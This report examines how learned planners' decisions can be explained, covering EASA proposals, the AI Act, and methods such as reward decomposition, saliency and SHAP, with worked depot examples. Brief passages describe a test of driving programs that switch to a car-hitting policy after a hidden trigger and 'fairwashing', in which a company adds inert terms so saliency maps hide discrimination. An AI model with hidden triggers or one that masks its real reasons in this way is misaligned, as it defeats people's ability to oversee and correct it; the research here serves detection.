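EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025. The specifications respond to the AI Act's requirements and are meant to apply later in areas of aviation that Article 108 does not cover. Once final, they would be technical standards for judging applications rather than legislation.

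Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's Concept Paper is guidance. It added reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems in June 2026. Comments closed on 12 August, and EASA plans a consolidation phase next. The five attributes of a useful explanation and the objective on recording data, EXP-09, come from the previous issue, which is also guidance, so they are not legal duties. In its September conference paper, EASA still described both NPA 2025-07 and Issue 03 as proposals and named no final rule based on either.

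That paper also suggests that aviation organisations may not need to have an AI tool formally qualified if they fully and independently verify its outputs. Otherwise, they should have it qualified to a level that matches the risk. This is reasonable, but it makes the quality of human review a legal as well as a practical matter. The students who accepted more than a quarter of the wrong advice were supposed to check all the advice they received. A company that wants to skip qualification because people review the outputs should have to show that those reviewers catch errors and don't simply approve what the tool produces.

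### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's Standing General Order has required companies that make or operate automated vehicles to report crashes. The version that took effect in June 2025 gave companies five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those involving a death, if the automated system was running at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The report describes the vehicle, the conditions and what happened, but it does not have to explain why the software chose its path.

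The order covers crashes, so it would not have required Waymo to report the car that passed a school bus in Austin or the cars that waited at dark traffic lights in San Francisco. Both events revealed more about remote supervision than many minor collisions would.

United Nations (UN) Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires cars to record when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre. These records can show whether the driver or the system was in control at the moment of a crash. Manufacturers must also report critical incidents to the authorities that approved the vehicle. UN vehicle regulations bind only the countries that apply them, which do not include the United States. UN negotiators planned to follow Regulation 157 in 2026 with a broader regulation on automated driving systems.

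### Must an explanation be faithful?

None of these rules uses the word "faithful" or sets a test for whether an explanation describes what produced a decision. Lawyers could reasonably read the AI Act in two ways.

On the narrower reading, the Act requires only enough information to oversee the system. Article 13 requires "sufficiently transparent" operation and mentions explaining outputs only where applicable. Article 14 requires only what is appropriate and proportionate. Even Article 86 concerns the main elements of the deployer's decision, which a manager could describe without knowing how the model worked. A provider could therefore comply by supplying a well-tested planner, a list of its limits, a clear display and a stop button.

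The broader reading starts from the duty to let overseers "correctly interpret" the output. A reviewer cannot do that if the message gives congestion as the reason for a decision the planner based on the time of day. Article 13 also requires instructions to be correct, and an explanation with an invented reason is hardly meaningful under Article 86.

The broader reading has the most support where personal data is involved. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman who was refused a phone contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that the GDPR entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. This comes close to requiring a faithful, contrastive explanation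 of a single decision. However, the ruling would not help the depot's investigator, because vehicle 12's route was not a decision about a person.

For operational planners, the narrower reading fits the text better. The broader arguments show that an explanation should not mislead people, but not that every decision must have one. No court has yet had to choose between these readings of Articles 13 and 14, which do not apply until December 2027. In the meantime, a provider that doubts its post-hoc explanations has a much stronger legal reason to remove them from the screen than to find out whether they are true.

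## How can a planner's choice be explained?

A company that wants explanations on the reviewer's screen needs a way to produce them. With a search or optimisation planner, engineers can change the planning problem and solve it again. With a trained policy, they usually have to examine its scores, run it on altered inputs or train a simpler model to copy it. The main methods help with different questions:

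| Method | What it needs | Question it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive re-planning | A planner that can solve a modified problem | Why this plan and not mine? |
| Conflicting constraints | A solver that can prove no plan exists | Why is there no plan? |
| Model reconciliation | An estimate of what the reviewer believes | What have I got wrong? |
| Gradient saliency | Access to the neural network | Which inputs affect the score most? |
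| Reward decomposition | A separate score for each kind of reward | What did the planner trade off? |
| Imitation by a decision tree | Many recorded decisions | What rules does it roughly follow? |
| Counterfactual situation | A policy that engineers can run on altered inputs | What would have changed the choice? |
| Behaviour summary | Recordings of many trips | How does it usually behave? |
| Text from a language model | Facts about the decision, ideally from another method | What does this mean in plain words? |

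### Forcing the alternative

Suppose the depot used a search planner, and the reviewer asked why vehicle 7 did not take the short aisle. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, set out four steps for answering such a question:

1. The user asks why the plan does one thing and not another.
2. Software turns the question into a constraint, here "vehicle 7 uses the short aisle".
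3. It adds the constraint to the original planning problem.
4. The planner solves the new problem, and the user compares the two plans and their costs.

The new plan might bring vehicle 7 to the door 10 seconds later on average and delay vehicle 4 by 25 seconds. Comparing only the two aisles would miss the delay to vehicle 4. The reviewer could then add another constraint, such as keeping vehicle 4 on time, and see whether any plan satisfies both constraints.

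Krarup and colleagues showed 15 participants videos of plans and collected 168 questions from them. Nearly half were about why the plan included a particular action. Others were about why an action was missing, why one action was used instead of another, or why actions happened in a certain order or at a certain time. The researchers wrote constraints for seven types of question, which made up about 90% of the total.

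They then randomly generated 840 questions about crew schedules on a space station, goods depots and lifts. For each problem, the median extra planning time was under four seconds, although one question added almost two minutes. For about a tenth of the questions, the planner found no plan in the time allowed. The depot's reviewer, who has half a minute, could not rely on getting an answer in time. But if each flagging rule came with a likely alternative, the planner could work out a plan for that alternative before the notice appeared.

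Asking a question can also improve the plan. In one depot problem, a randomly generated question led the planner to a schedule a third shorter than its original one. The planner had not found the best plan in the time it had, and the constraint added by the question steered it towards a better one. However, re-planning cannot expose an error in the planner's model. If the model has the wrong length for the longer aisle, both plans will rely on that wrong length.

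Krarup and colleagues also had 20 volunteers question a small plan for two warehouse robots. Half saw the differences between plans and their costs highlighted, while the others just saw the plans side by side. The first group typically "somewhat agreed" that the explanations were satisfying, and the second was neutral. Both groups averaged more than 20 minutes on the task. The study measured satisfaction, so it cannot show whether the highlighting helped anyone find a bad plan.

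Some systems offer alternatives without being asked. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions, which they call the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission grid operator. It searches for a range of good but different options and presents evidence for and against each, instead of recommending one. This is meant to make better use of operators' expertise and keep them from relying on the software too much or too little. But students in the uncrewed-vehicle experiments made fewer correct choices without a recommendation, so grid operators may too.

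### When no plan exists

Sometimes a planner has no plan to explain. Suppose the longer aisle is 120 metres long and vehicle 7 must

- arrive within 50 seconds
- stay out of the short aisle, which is closed for cleaning
- drive no faster than 2 metres a second
- finish with at least 20% of its battery charge.

The longer aisle takes 60 seconds at that speed, so the planner reports that it can't meet all the constraints. The reviewer can't tell from that message which constraint to change.

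Software can find the conflict by removing one constraint at a time and solving again. If it removes the battery rule, there is still no plan, so it leaves that rule out. If it removes the deadline, the closure or the speed limit, a plan becomes possible, so it puts each of these back. These three constraints cannot all be met together, although any two of them can. The reviewer then knows that extending the deadline by ten seconds would resolve the conflict and that changing the battery rule would not.

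This procedure always finds a set with no unnecessary constraints, but not always the smallest such set. Removing the constraints in a different order may produce a smaller set, and finding the smallest usually takes many more attempts. There may also be a second conflict, so the planner has to run again after the reviewer changes something.

The solver must also be able to prove that no plan exists. On two of the crew-scheduling problems, Krarup and colleagues' planner found no plan in any of the 20 cases where a question banned an action. The banned actions may have been essential, but running out of time without finding a plan would not prove it.

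### Finding what the reviewer has wrong

A reviewer may object to a sound plan because of a mistaken belief. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues argued that explanations of plans usually relied only on the planner's own model, and called this a "soliloquy". They proposed explaining how that model differs from the person's.

The textbook *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines the method formally. Let M be the planner's model, H the person's understanding of it, and π* the best plan according to M. An explanation is a set of changes E to the person's model such that

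π* is also the best plan according to H + E

Software searches for the smallest set of corrections to the reviewer's beliefs that makes the planner's choice the better one. Suppose the depot's reviewer believes that a queue forms in the short aisle one time in five and that the longer aisle takes 55 seconds. In the planner's model, a queue forms half the time and the longer aisle takes 60 seconds. By the reviewer's figures, the short aisle is better because it averages 52 seconds. Correcting the longer aisle's time to 60 seconds would only widen the short aisle's lead. Correcting the chance of a queue raises the short aisle's average to 70 seconds, which makes the longer aisle better whether it takes 55 seconds or 60. The message therefore needs only one fact: "At this hour, queues form half the time."

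This is an efficient explanation if the planner is right. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) states that the method assumes the planner's model is correct and the planner has access to an approximation of the person's model. Both assumptions are doubtful in the depot. A reviewer who has just seen a puddle is better informed than the planner, but the method would treat the disagreement as the reviewer's mistake. The planner also has no obvious way to learn what each reviewer believes about queues.

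Later work relaxes the second assumption. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) reviews methods that produce one explanation to fit several possible versions of the person's model. It also reports studies in which people who looked at planning problems on maps understood these explanations and considered them necessary. Krarup and colleagues avoid the assumption by letting the person ask questions. Their approach seems safer for the depot because a reviewer can rule out the longer aisle without having to add the wet floor to the planner's model.

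### Gradient saliency

Re-planning and reconciliation both need a planning model that people can read and edit. For a neural network, a common starting point is to measure how sensitive its output is to each input. Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman did this for image classifiers in 2013, using gradients to find the pixels that most affected a classification. For a planner that computes Q-values, the formula is

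saliency of input i = ∂Q_max / ∂sᵢ

Here sᵢ is one input, a number in the description of the situation, and Q_max is the score of the best action. The gradient is the rate at which Q_max changes when sᵢ changes slightly. Software calculates the gradient for every input, scales the results to make them comparable, and draws them as a bar chart or heat map.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) applies the formula to a simulated aircraft crossing a square of airspace 40 nautical miles wide. The aircraft had to avoid a circular no-fly zone, and at each step the planner could turn it five degrees left or right or keep it straight. In a sample flight, the zone's coordinates had the tallest bars as the aircraft passed close to it, and the target's coordinates had the tallest bars later. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret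 this as a shift from safety to reaching the goal. However, the zone they describe is always in the centre of the map, so its bars measure how the score would change if the zone moved, which never happened in training. The study had no human participants.

Even an accurate gradient may not explain a choice. Suppose the depot's planner receives the chance of a queue in the short aisle, *p*, as an input. With one point lost for every ten seconds of travel, the short aisle's score is −(4 + 6*p*) and the longer aisle's is always −6. At *p* = 0.5, the longer aisle has the best score, and changing *p* slightly does not affect that score. The chart would therefore show a saliency of zero for the queue, even though the planner chose the longer aisle only because of the possible queue. To explain this preference, engineers should calculate the gradient of the longer aisle's score minus the short aisle's.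 That gradient is 6.

Engineers can also change the input in a way that people can picture, then run the network again. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) removed a tank from a strategy game, or turned a friendly object into an enemy, and subtracted the new score from the old one. In the depot, engineers could remove vehicle 4 from the input and see how much each aisle's score changed. A reviewer would understand "vehicle 4 lowers the short aisle's score by two points" more easily than a gradient.

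*Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control* (Hamm, 2026) tested related displays with 26 people from industry and science. One display used SHAP to mark the aircraft that most influenced a decision. Another was a heat map of the actions the policy would choose in different situations, and a third came from planners built to indicate whether they were following a route or avoiding a conflict. Understanding improved by 19% to 61%, depending on the task, while trust rose by only 0.22 on a five-point scale. The wide range suggests that a display can help much more with some questions than with others.

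### Reward decomposition for vehicle 7

A total score hides the trade-offs behind it. Reward decomposition keeps them visible by having the planner learn a separate Q-value for each kind of reward and add them up:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + Q₃(s, a) + …

The scores of −7 and −6 on the reviewer's original screen came from a reward that counted only travel time, so there was nothing to separate. Suppose the depot's designers introduce penalties for travel, congestion and missed deadlines, then retrain the planner. Vehicle 7's options now have these scores:

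| | Travel | Congestion | Deadlines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer aisle (chosen) | −4 | −1 | −2 | −7 |
| Short aisle | −2 | −6 | −1 | −9 |
| Difference | −2 | +5 | −1 | +2 |

The longer aisle is two points worse for travel and one point worse for deadlines, but its five-point advantage on congestion outweighs both combined.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues turned this reasoning into a rule for shortening explanations. Software adds up the disadvantages of the chosen action, here 2 + 1 = 3. It then takes the advantages from largest to smallest until their sum exceeds that total. Congestion scores 5, so it is enough alone. A second step selects the fewest disadvantages needed to show why each listed advantage is needed. With only one advantage listed, any disadvantage would do, and the rule picks the largest, travel.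 The screen could read "Avoids congestion, but the trip is longer." The rule saves little reading with three kinds of reward, but it could save more for planners that have ten or more.

Researchers first split rewards to make learning faster. Erwig, Fern and colleagues, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, used the idea for explanation in 2018. The following year, Juozapaitis and colleagues showed that an existing way of learning the separate scores could make them misleading. It updated each score as if the planner would pursue only that kind of reward from then on:

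Q_c(s, a) moves towards r_c + γ max Q_c(s′, a′)

In this formula, r_c is the reward of type c, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over all possible next actions a′. The congestion score is therefore calculated as if vehicle 7 will always do whatever avoids queues, even when the planner would accept a queue to meet a deadline. In a small grid game, a program trained this way stopped directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its score for gold was calculated as if it could still collect gold, and its score for treasure as if it would take the treasure, so staying put scored higher than collecting either.

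The correction is to use the same next action for every score, namely the action a⁺ with the best total:

Q_c(s, a) moves towards r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺)

Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that this method converges to the correct value for each kind of reward when the planner stores its scores in a table. Neural networks have no such guarantee, though the ones they trained came close to the correct values in the grid game.

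Reward decomposition shows the scores the planner uses to choose, which is an advantage over methods that approximate a finished planner. But designers must separate the rewards before training, and they can only separate rewards they included. The five-point difference also doesn't show whether the planner predicted congestion from the positions of other vehicles or just from the time of day.

Opinions differ on who should see these scores. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study of a possible future trial based on Project Bluebird, recommends the method mainly to developers and regulators, who need to know whether a planner weighs safety and efficiency correctly. That seems right for air traffic, where controllers have seconds to decide, but in the depot one short sentence about congestion might still help.

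### Showing what happens next

Points are an awkward unit for a reviewer who thinks in seconds and deliveries. Septon, Amitai and Amir, in *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, observe that reward decomposition gives values for the alternatives without showing how they turn out, so they add clips that contrast the planner's behaviour. Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, instead train a separate predictor of what each action will lead to at each future step. With the depot's original travel times, its output for vehicle 7 might be:

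| Chance of having arrived after | Longer aisle | Short aisle |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 0% | 50% |
| 60 seconds | 100% | 50% |
| 100 seconds | 100% | 100% |

A reviewer who knows that the lorry at the loading door leaves in 45 seconds can see that the short aisle is better, because the longer one is certain to be too late. On average times alone (70 seconds for the short aisle, 60 for the longer one), the longer aisle would have looked better. The planner's forecasts could still be wrong, but they are about events, so the depot can check them against earlier trips.

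### Copying the policy with a decision tree

A decision tree works through a series of yes-or-no questions, so people can trace how it reached any decision. Engineers can record what a neural network does in many situations and train a tree to imitate it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) lists 17 papers that copy policies this way, the earliest by Cichosz and Pawelczak in 2014.

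In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a decision tree with at most 100 endpoints to copy a neural network that relieves overloaded power lines by changing how equipment is connected inside substations. The simulated grid had 20 lines and 219 possible actions. To collect training examples, they ran the network and recorded situations in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit. For each situation, they stored three actions sampled from the network's probabilities.

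The tree chose the network's top-ranked action in 78.3% of test situations and one of its top three in 99.9%. Its first branch depended on which of a substation's conductors a particular piece of equipment was connected to, which an engineer could check on a diagram.

The tree is a useful guide to what the network usually does, but it is weaker evidence of why. In more than a fifth of the test situations, the tree led to a different action from the network's first choice. When Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled the inputs to see which mattered, they found that the network's choices depended mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree's depended mainly on how equipment was connected. An operator could therefore use the tree to predict many of the network's actions correctly but misunderstand the reasons for them.

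Surprisingly, the tree also controlled the grid better than the network did, keeping it running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 simulations, against 37 for the network. An operator who got the same result on a real grid might do better to run the tree instead, which would remove any mismatch between the planner and its explanation.

### Counterfactual situations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the situation that would have led to a different choice. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell popularised the idea in 2017 for automated decisions about people, such as loan refusals. For a planner, software starts with the situation *s* and an alternative action *b*, then looks for the most similar situation *s′* in which the policy would choose *b*:

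minimise distance(s, s′), subject to π(s′) = b

In an example from the Bluebird case study, the planner recommends turning one aircraft left because another is closing from the right. It also reports that it would not have recommended the turn if the second aircraft had been 5 nautical miles further away. A controller can use this to judge whether the planner is too cautious.

Vehicle 7's notice already includes a counterfactual, which is that the choice reverses when the chance of a queue falls below one in three. A counterfactual for a trained policy might reveal more. If the smallest change that sends vehicle 7 down the short aisle is moving the clock from 11:00 to 11:20, with every vehicle in the same place, then the planner is relying on the time of day, which neither a congestion message nor a reward table would show.

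Designers have to define the distance between situations, and their definition determines which explanation the reviewer sees. For example, they have to decide whether shifting the clock by 20 minutes is a bigger change than moving vehicle 4 by ten metres. They also have to exclude impossible situations, such as two vehicles in the same spot. Saulières notes that there has been relatively little work on counterfactuals for reinforcement learning.

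### Summaries of typical behaviour

A reviewer who has never seen the planner handle a blocked door cannot learn much about that from an explanation of vehicle 7's route. Policy summaries show selected recordings instead. HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018, selects the moments when the choice of action matters most, measured by

importance of s = highest Q-value − lowest Q-value

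Under the depot's new reward, vehicle 7's choice has an importance of 2. A junction where one turn scores −5 and the other leads into a jam and scores −45 has an importance of 40, so a summary would include that junction first. Software plays a short clip of what happened around each selected moment. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) adds the separate reward scores to such clips, so viewers see both typical behaviour and the trade-offs behind it.

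These summaries suit training better than a 30-second review. They also depend on the planner's own estimate of importance, so if the planner gives a wet floor and a dry one the same scores, the summaries won't mark the wet one as worth watching.

An investigator would rather search the recordings than accept a fixed selection. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) compares HIGHLIGHTS with ASQ-IT, a system that lets users request clips of particular behaviour. The researchers built driving programs that switched to a second policy after a trigger event, and in one case the second policy tried to hit other cars. Participants had to identify the trigger, a task that closely resembles an investigator's job. However, only eight people used ASQ-IT and five used HIGHLIGHTS, too few to establish which system works better.

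### Text from a language model

Language models can turn any of these outputs into sentences. In an early example, *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) gave a language model access to a robot's separate reward scores. Given the differences −2, +5 and −1 for vehicle 7, a model might write, "The longer aisle avoids a likely queue, which matters more here than the extra distance." Reviewers could also ask follow-up questions.

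Whether the text is based on evidence depends on what the language model receives. The three differences support its account of the trade-off, although "a likely queue" is already an interpretation of a congestion score. Given only the route and a map, the model would have to guess at the trade-off, and the guess might read just as well. A cautious design would print the scores beside the text so that the reviewer could compare them.

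*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which participants predict a program's next move, first without an explanation and then with one. They also say whether each explanation seems made up. The predictions are the more useful measure, because people who cannot see inside the program can only judge whether an explanation is plausible.

### Can people predict the planner?

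Researchers can compare explanation methods by testing users' predictions instead of asking which method they like. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes giving users a situation and an explanation, then asking which action the planner will take or what goal it is pursuing. An explanation that names the chosen action gives away the answer to the first question, so the test does not suit displays like vehicle 7's notice unless researchers hide the action.

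Anderson and colleagues compared saliency maps with reward bars in their strategy game. They divided 124 people without AI training into four groups, who saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. At each of 14 points, participants predicted which object the program would attack before seeing what it did and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the program made decisions.

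People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither. The two kinds of explanation also helped people notice different things. Only eight people noticed that the program irrationally predicted a penalty for harming its own side, and all eight had seen reward bars. Ten of the 15 people who noticed that the program behaved differently when it was about to die had seen saliency maps.

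The prediction results were much less encouraging, with no group consistently the most accurate. At three of the 14 points, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. People with both also accounted for 63% of the cases in which someone ran out of time, even though the limit was at least eight minutes, and some of them complained of confusion. At four other points, at least three quarters of the people without explanations predicted correctly, so explanations could add little. A depot that put a saliency map and a reward table on the same notice could easily make its reviewers slower and no better at predicting the planner's choices.

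Explanations may need to cover other vehicles as well. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested explanations of when a simulated search-and-rescue team would do a task, why it had not done one, or what it might do next. Users answered more prediction questions correctly with these explanations than with those from an older method that described each team member separately. The paper attributes the improvement to showing how the members depend on one another and which events are uncertain. In the depot, a reviewer would probably predict vehicle 7's route better if the explanation mentioned that vehicle 4 was waiting for the same door.

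The most worrying result for reviewers is that people understood unsafe programs less well than safe ones, even with explanations. *xSRL* (2024) asked 270 people what safe and unsafe navigation programs would do and why. With explanations of single decisions, they answered 69% of questions correctly for safe programs but only 48% for unsafe ones. Explanations of the overall policy raised these figures to 74% and 60%. Combining the two types of explanation raised accuracy to 77% for safe programs but made no difference for unsafe ones.

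A reviewer can also predict a planner's choice without noticing that it is wrong. A reviewer who knows that the planner always avoids queues could correctly predict that vehicle 12 would take the longer aisle, then approve the route without thinking about the floor. To test whether an explanation helps reviewers correct the planner, the depot would have to ask them, for each test case, which route the planner will choose and whether it should.

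## How far can a post-hoc explanation of a learned planner be trusted?

A post-hoc explanation can mislead people in three ways. It can misreport the planner, as when the depot's screen attributes a route to congestion but the planner chose it because of the time of day. It can report the planner accurately when the planner is wrong. Or the explanation and the planner can both be right, and the reader can still draw a conclusion that neither supports. A more faithful explanation method would help only with the first problem.

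### A faithful explanation of a bad choice

After the depot retrained its planner with separate penalties, the longer aisle beat the short one by two points for vehicle 7, mainly because the planner gave the short aisle −6 for congestion. Suppose the lorries that used to block the short aisle now load elsewhere, and its true congestion score is −3:

| | Travel | Congestion | Deadlines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
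| Longer aisle (chosen) | −4 | −1 | −2 | −7 |
| Short aisle, planner's estimate | −2 | −6 | −1 | −9 |
| Short aisle, true value | −2 | −3 | −1 | −6 |

The longer aisle's lead changes from +2 to −1, so vehicle 7 should take the short aisle. The screen still reads "Avoids congestion, but the trip is longer", which is a faithful account of why the planner chose the longer aisle. A reviewer who reads this explanation may object less than one who was given none.

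No test of faithfulness can detect this mistake. The depot has to compare the planner's forecasts with what happens in the aisle, but the planner sends few vehicles into an aisle it scores badly, so it could avoid the short aisle for months without any evidence that the queues have gone. The depot could get some evidence by sending a small random share of vehicles that way, or by studying trips on which a reviewer overrode the planner.

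### What readers add

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) tested how people read explanations known to be faithful, using simple, transparent models of disease risk. Most of the 200 participants knew little or nothing about machine learning. For each explanation, they judged one statement that it supported and one that it could not settle.

When shown a chart of how two inputs changed the prediction, 85% of people were right about the statement it supported, compared with 68% for feature importance, 53% for counterfactuals and 50% for a description of the model's structure. People were much worse at recognising what an explanation left open. They did best with counterfactuals, but only 39% were right. Among people who saw feature importance, those who read too much into it were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

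According to Vehicle 7's notice, the choice reverses if the chance of a queue falls below one in three. The notice does not rank the planner's reasons, but a reviewer could easily infer from it that queues matter most. Trained reviewers may be better at avoiding this inference than members of the public reading about unfamiliar diseases. The depot could check by asking reviewers both what they can and what they cannot conclude from a notice.

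### Three correct answers about one queue

Engineers who apply several explanation methods to one decision often get different explanations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median correlation between their feature rankings was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) reports that LIME, Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP frequently gave contradictory explanations. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

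Such methods can disagree without any of them making an error. With the depot's original travel-time scores, the longer aisle's lead over the short one is 6*p* − 2, where *p* is the chance of a queue. For vehicle 7, *p* is 0.5. Suppose it also averages 0.5 over all trips:

| Method | Calculation | Importance of the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in the lead for each unit of *p* | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients, compared with an empty aisle | 6 × (0.5 − 0) | 3 |
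| SHAP, compared with all trips | 6 × (0.5 − 0.5) | 0 |

The gradient measures how quickly the lead would change, Integrated Gradients measures the difference from an empty aisle, and SHAP measures the difference from a typical trip. The planner would have picked the short aisle if there had been no chance of a queue, but a reviewer who saw only the zero might conclude that queues had nothing to do with the choice.

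When attribution methods disagree, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends checking that they explain the same output, use the same inputs and reference point, and have run for long enough. If they still disagree, the disagreement is worth reporting.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can mislead in this way for almost any flexible model. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. One is that the contributions φ of all the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a reference set:

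φ₁ + φ₂ + … = f(x) − average of f

If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, an input's contribution depends only on its own function.

Suppose an engineer wants to use an input's contribution to tell whether the output would rise or fall if that input increased slightly. Let *a* be the engineer's chance of being right about the hardest model whose output rises, and *b* the chance for the hardest model whose output falls. The theorem states that

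a + b ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives exactly 1, so using the contribution is not guaranteed to do better. The proof uses the fact that a contribution also depends on how the model behaves at reference points far from the decision. If one model's output rises near the decision and another's falls, changing each model only at distant points can give both the same contribution. A neural network is flexible enough to be either model.

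A SHAP chart can still be right, because the theorem exempts simple models such as linear ones, and an engineer with additional knowledge of the planner may do better. But the problem also appeared in practice. When Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on standard datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether to raise or lower an input and at identifying which inputs the output was sensitive to. Plain gradients and LIME did better on simple tables of data, though not on images. The depot's list of positions and loads is more like a table, so a gradient may be a reasonable guide to small changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly with different inputs.

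Inputs that rise and fall together cause another difficulty. In the depot, queues form at particular times of day, so two equally good planners could rely on different inputs, one on the clock and the other on traffic. A ranking that is the same for both planners must misreport one of them, unless it ranks the two inputs equally. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a general version of this. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) offers a way to avoid the problem by scoring correlated inputs as a group. The depot's chart could then show one bar for "time and traffic", which would be less informative but easier to defend.

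*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative to someone who already knows the decision if it narrows down how the model might behave on other inputs. Gradients, SHAP values and counterfactuals are not informative in this sense if the model could be arbitrarily complex. They can be if engineers know that the model is simple enough, for example that its output never changes abruptly. Suppose the counterfactual is that vehicle 7 would have taken the short aisle if vehicle 4 had been 10 metres further away. Without some limit on how erratic the planner can be, the reviewer learns nothing about what it would have done if vehicle 4 had been 11 metres further away.

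### Saliency maps and the Breakout tunnel

Researchers have often used saliency maps to explain game-playing programs without testing those explanations. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 saliency-based claims about such programs, only three of which had further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested a popular claim about Breakout, a game of bouncing a ball against a wall of bricks. A program's saliency map was bright around a gap in the wall, which suggested that the program had learned to aim at such tunnels. If it had, the bright area should have followed the gap when they moved the wall sideways, but the brightness depended on where the gap was. In Amidar, a maze game, the map highlighted the displayed score. Changing the score in four different ways made the program play worse to varying degrees, but the maps stayed much the same.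 Atrey and colleagues concluded that researchers can use saliency maps to form hypotheses about a program, but not to confirm them.

Later work has added stricter tests. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) applied a check that some methods for image classifiers had already failed. The check scrambles what the network has learned and tests whether the map changes. If the map looks the same, it cannot be explaining the trained network. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) argues that keeping only the features a map highlights does not reproduce the program's choice of action, because these methods alter one small area at a time and miss combined effects. That paper proposes a rival method, so its criticism of the older ones may be biased.

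These tests can expose a bad map but cannot confirm a good one, because nobody knows what actually drives a trained network's decisions. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) addresses this by rebuilding the Atari games console in software that supports gradients. The rebuilt console's output exactly matches that of an existing emulator on all 64 supported games. Engineers know how the console produces each pixel, so they can check an explanation against the actual cause. So far, Maier and colleagues have demonstrated this only on the path from the joystick to the screen. People designed the console, so a method that works on it might still fail on a learned policy.

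### A no-fly zone that never moves

The study by Mehmeti and colleagues, in which a simulated aircraft flies around a no-fly zone, has the weakness that Atrey and colleagues described. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret the saliency bars from one sample flight as signs of awareness and changing priorities. They take the bars near the end to reflect "the agent's confidence in its trajectory", although the bars only measure how sensitive a score is to each input.

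The two bars for the no-fly zone have a more basic problem, because they represent inputs that never change in the set-up Mehmeti and colleagues describe. The network has six inputs: the aircraft's two coordinates, its distance from the target, its heading, and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. That centre is always at (20, 20), so its coordinates give the planner no information, and the planner can learn to avoid the zone from the aircraft's position alone.

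Let *z* be one of the zone's coordinates, and add a term to the trained network's score:

new Q = Q + k(z − 20)

Since *z* is always 20, the extra term is always zero, and the aircraft flies the same route as it would without it. But the term changes the gradient for *z* by *k*, which could be 1 or 1,000. The planner's behaviour therefore doesn't determine the height of the bar, which may depend on arbitrary factors such as the network's random starting values. The bar can still rise as the aircraft approaches the zone, because different parts of the network become active in different places, and this would make the planner appear to be responding to the zone even if it weren't.

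Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved a general version of this result. Training determines how a model responds to the kinds of variation in its data but doesn't determine its other gradients, which a dishonest company could exploit. In one example, a bank's model discriminates by gender, and the bank adds each applicant's tax bill as an input. Tax is always 40% of income, so the bank can add a large multiple of the difference between tax and 40% of income to the model's score. This term is always zero and changes no decision, but it makes the decisions appear to be based entirely on income and tax. Investigators should therefore be wary of a saliency map from a company with something to hide.

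Mehmeti and colleagues also calculate the gradient of the best action's score, but this may not explain the choice of action. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) shows this with noughts and crosses. In the example, the program must block its opponent's winning move. Both sides play perfectly, so every position leads to a draw and has a predicted value of zero. No square influences that value, even though the opponent's two marks determine the program's move.

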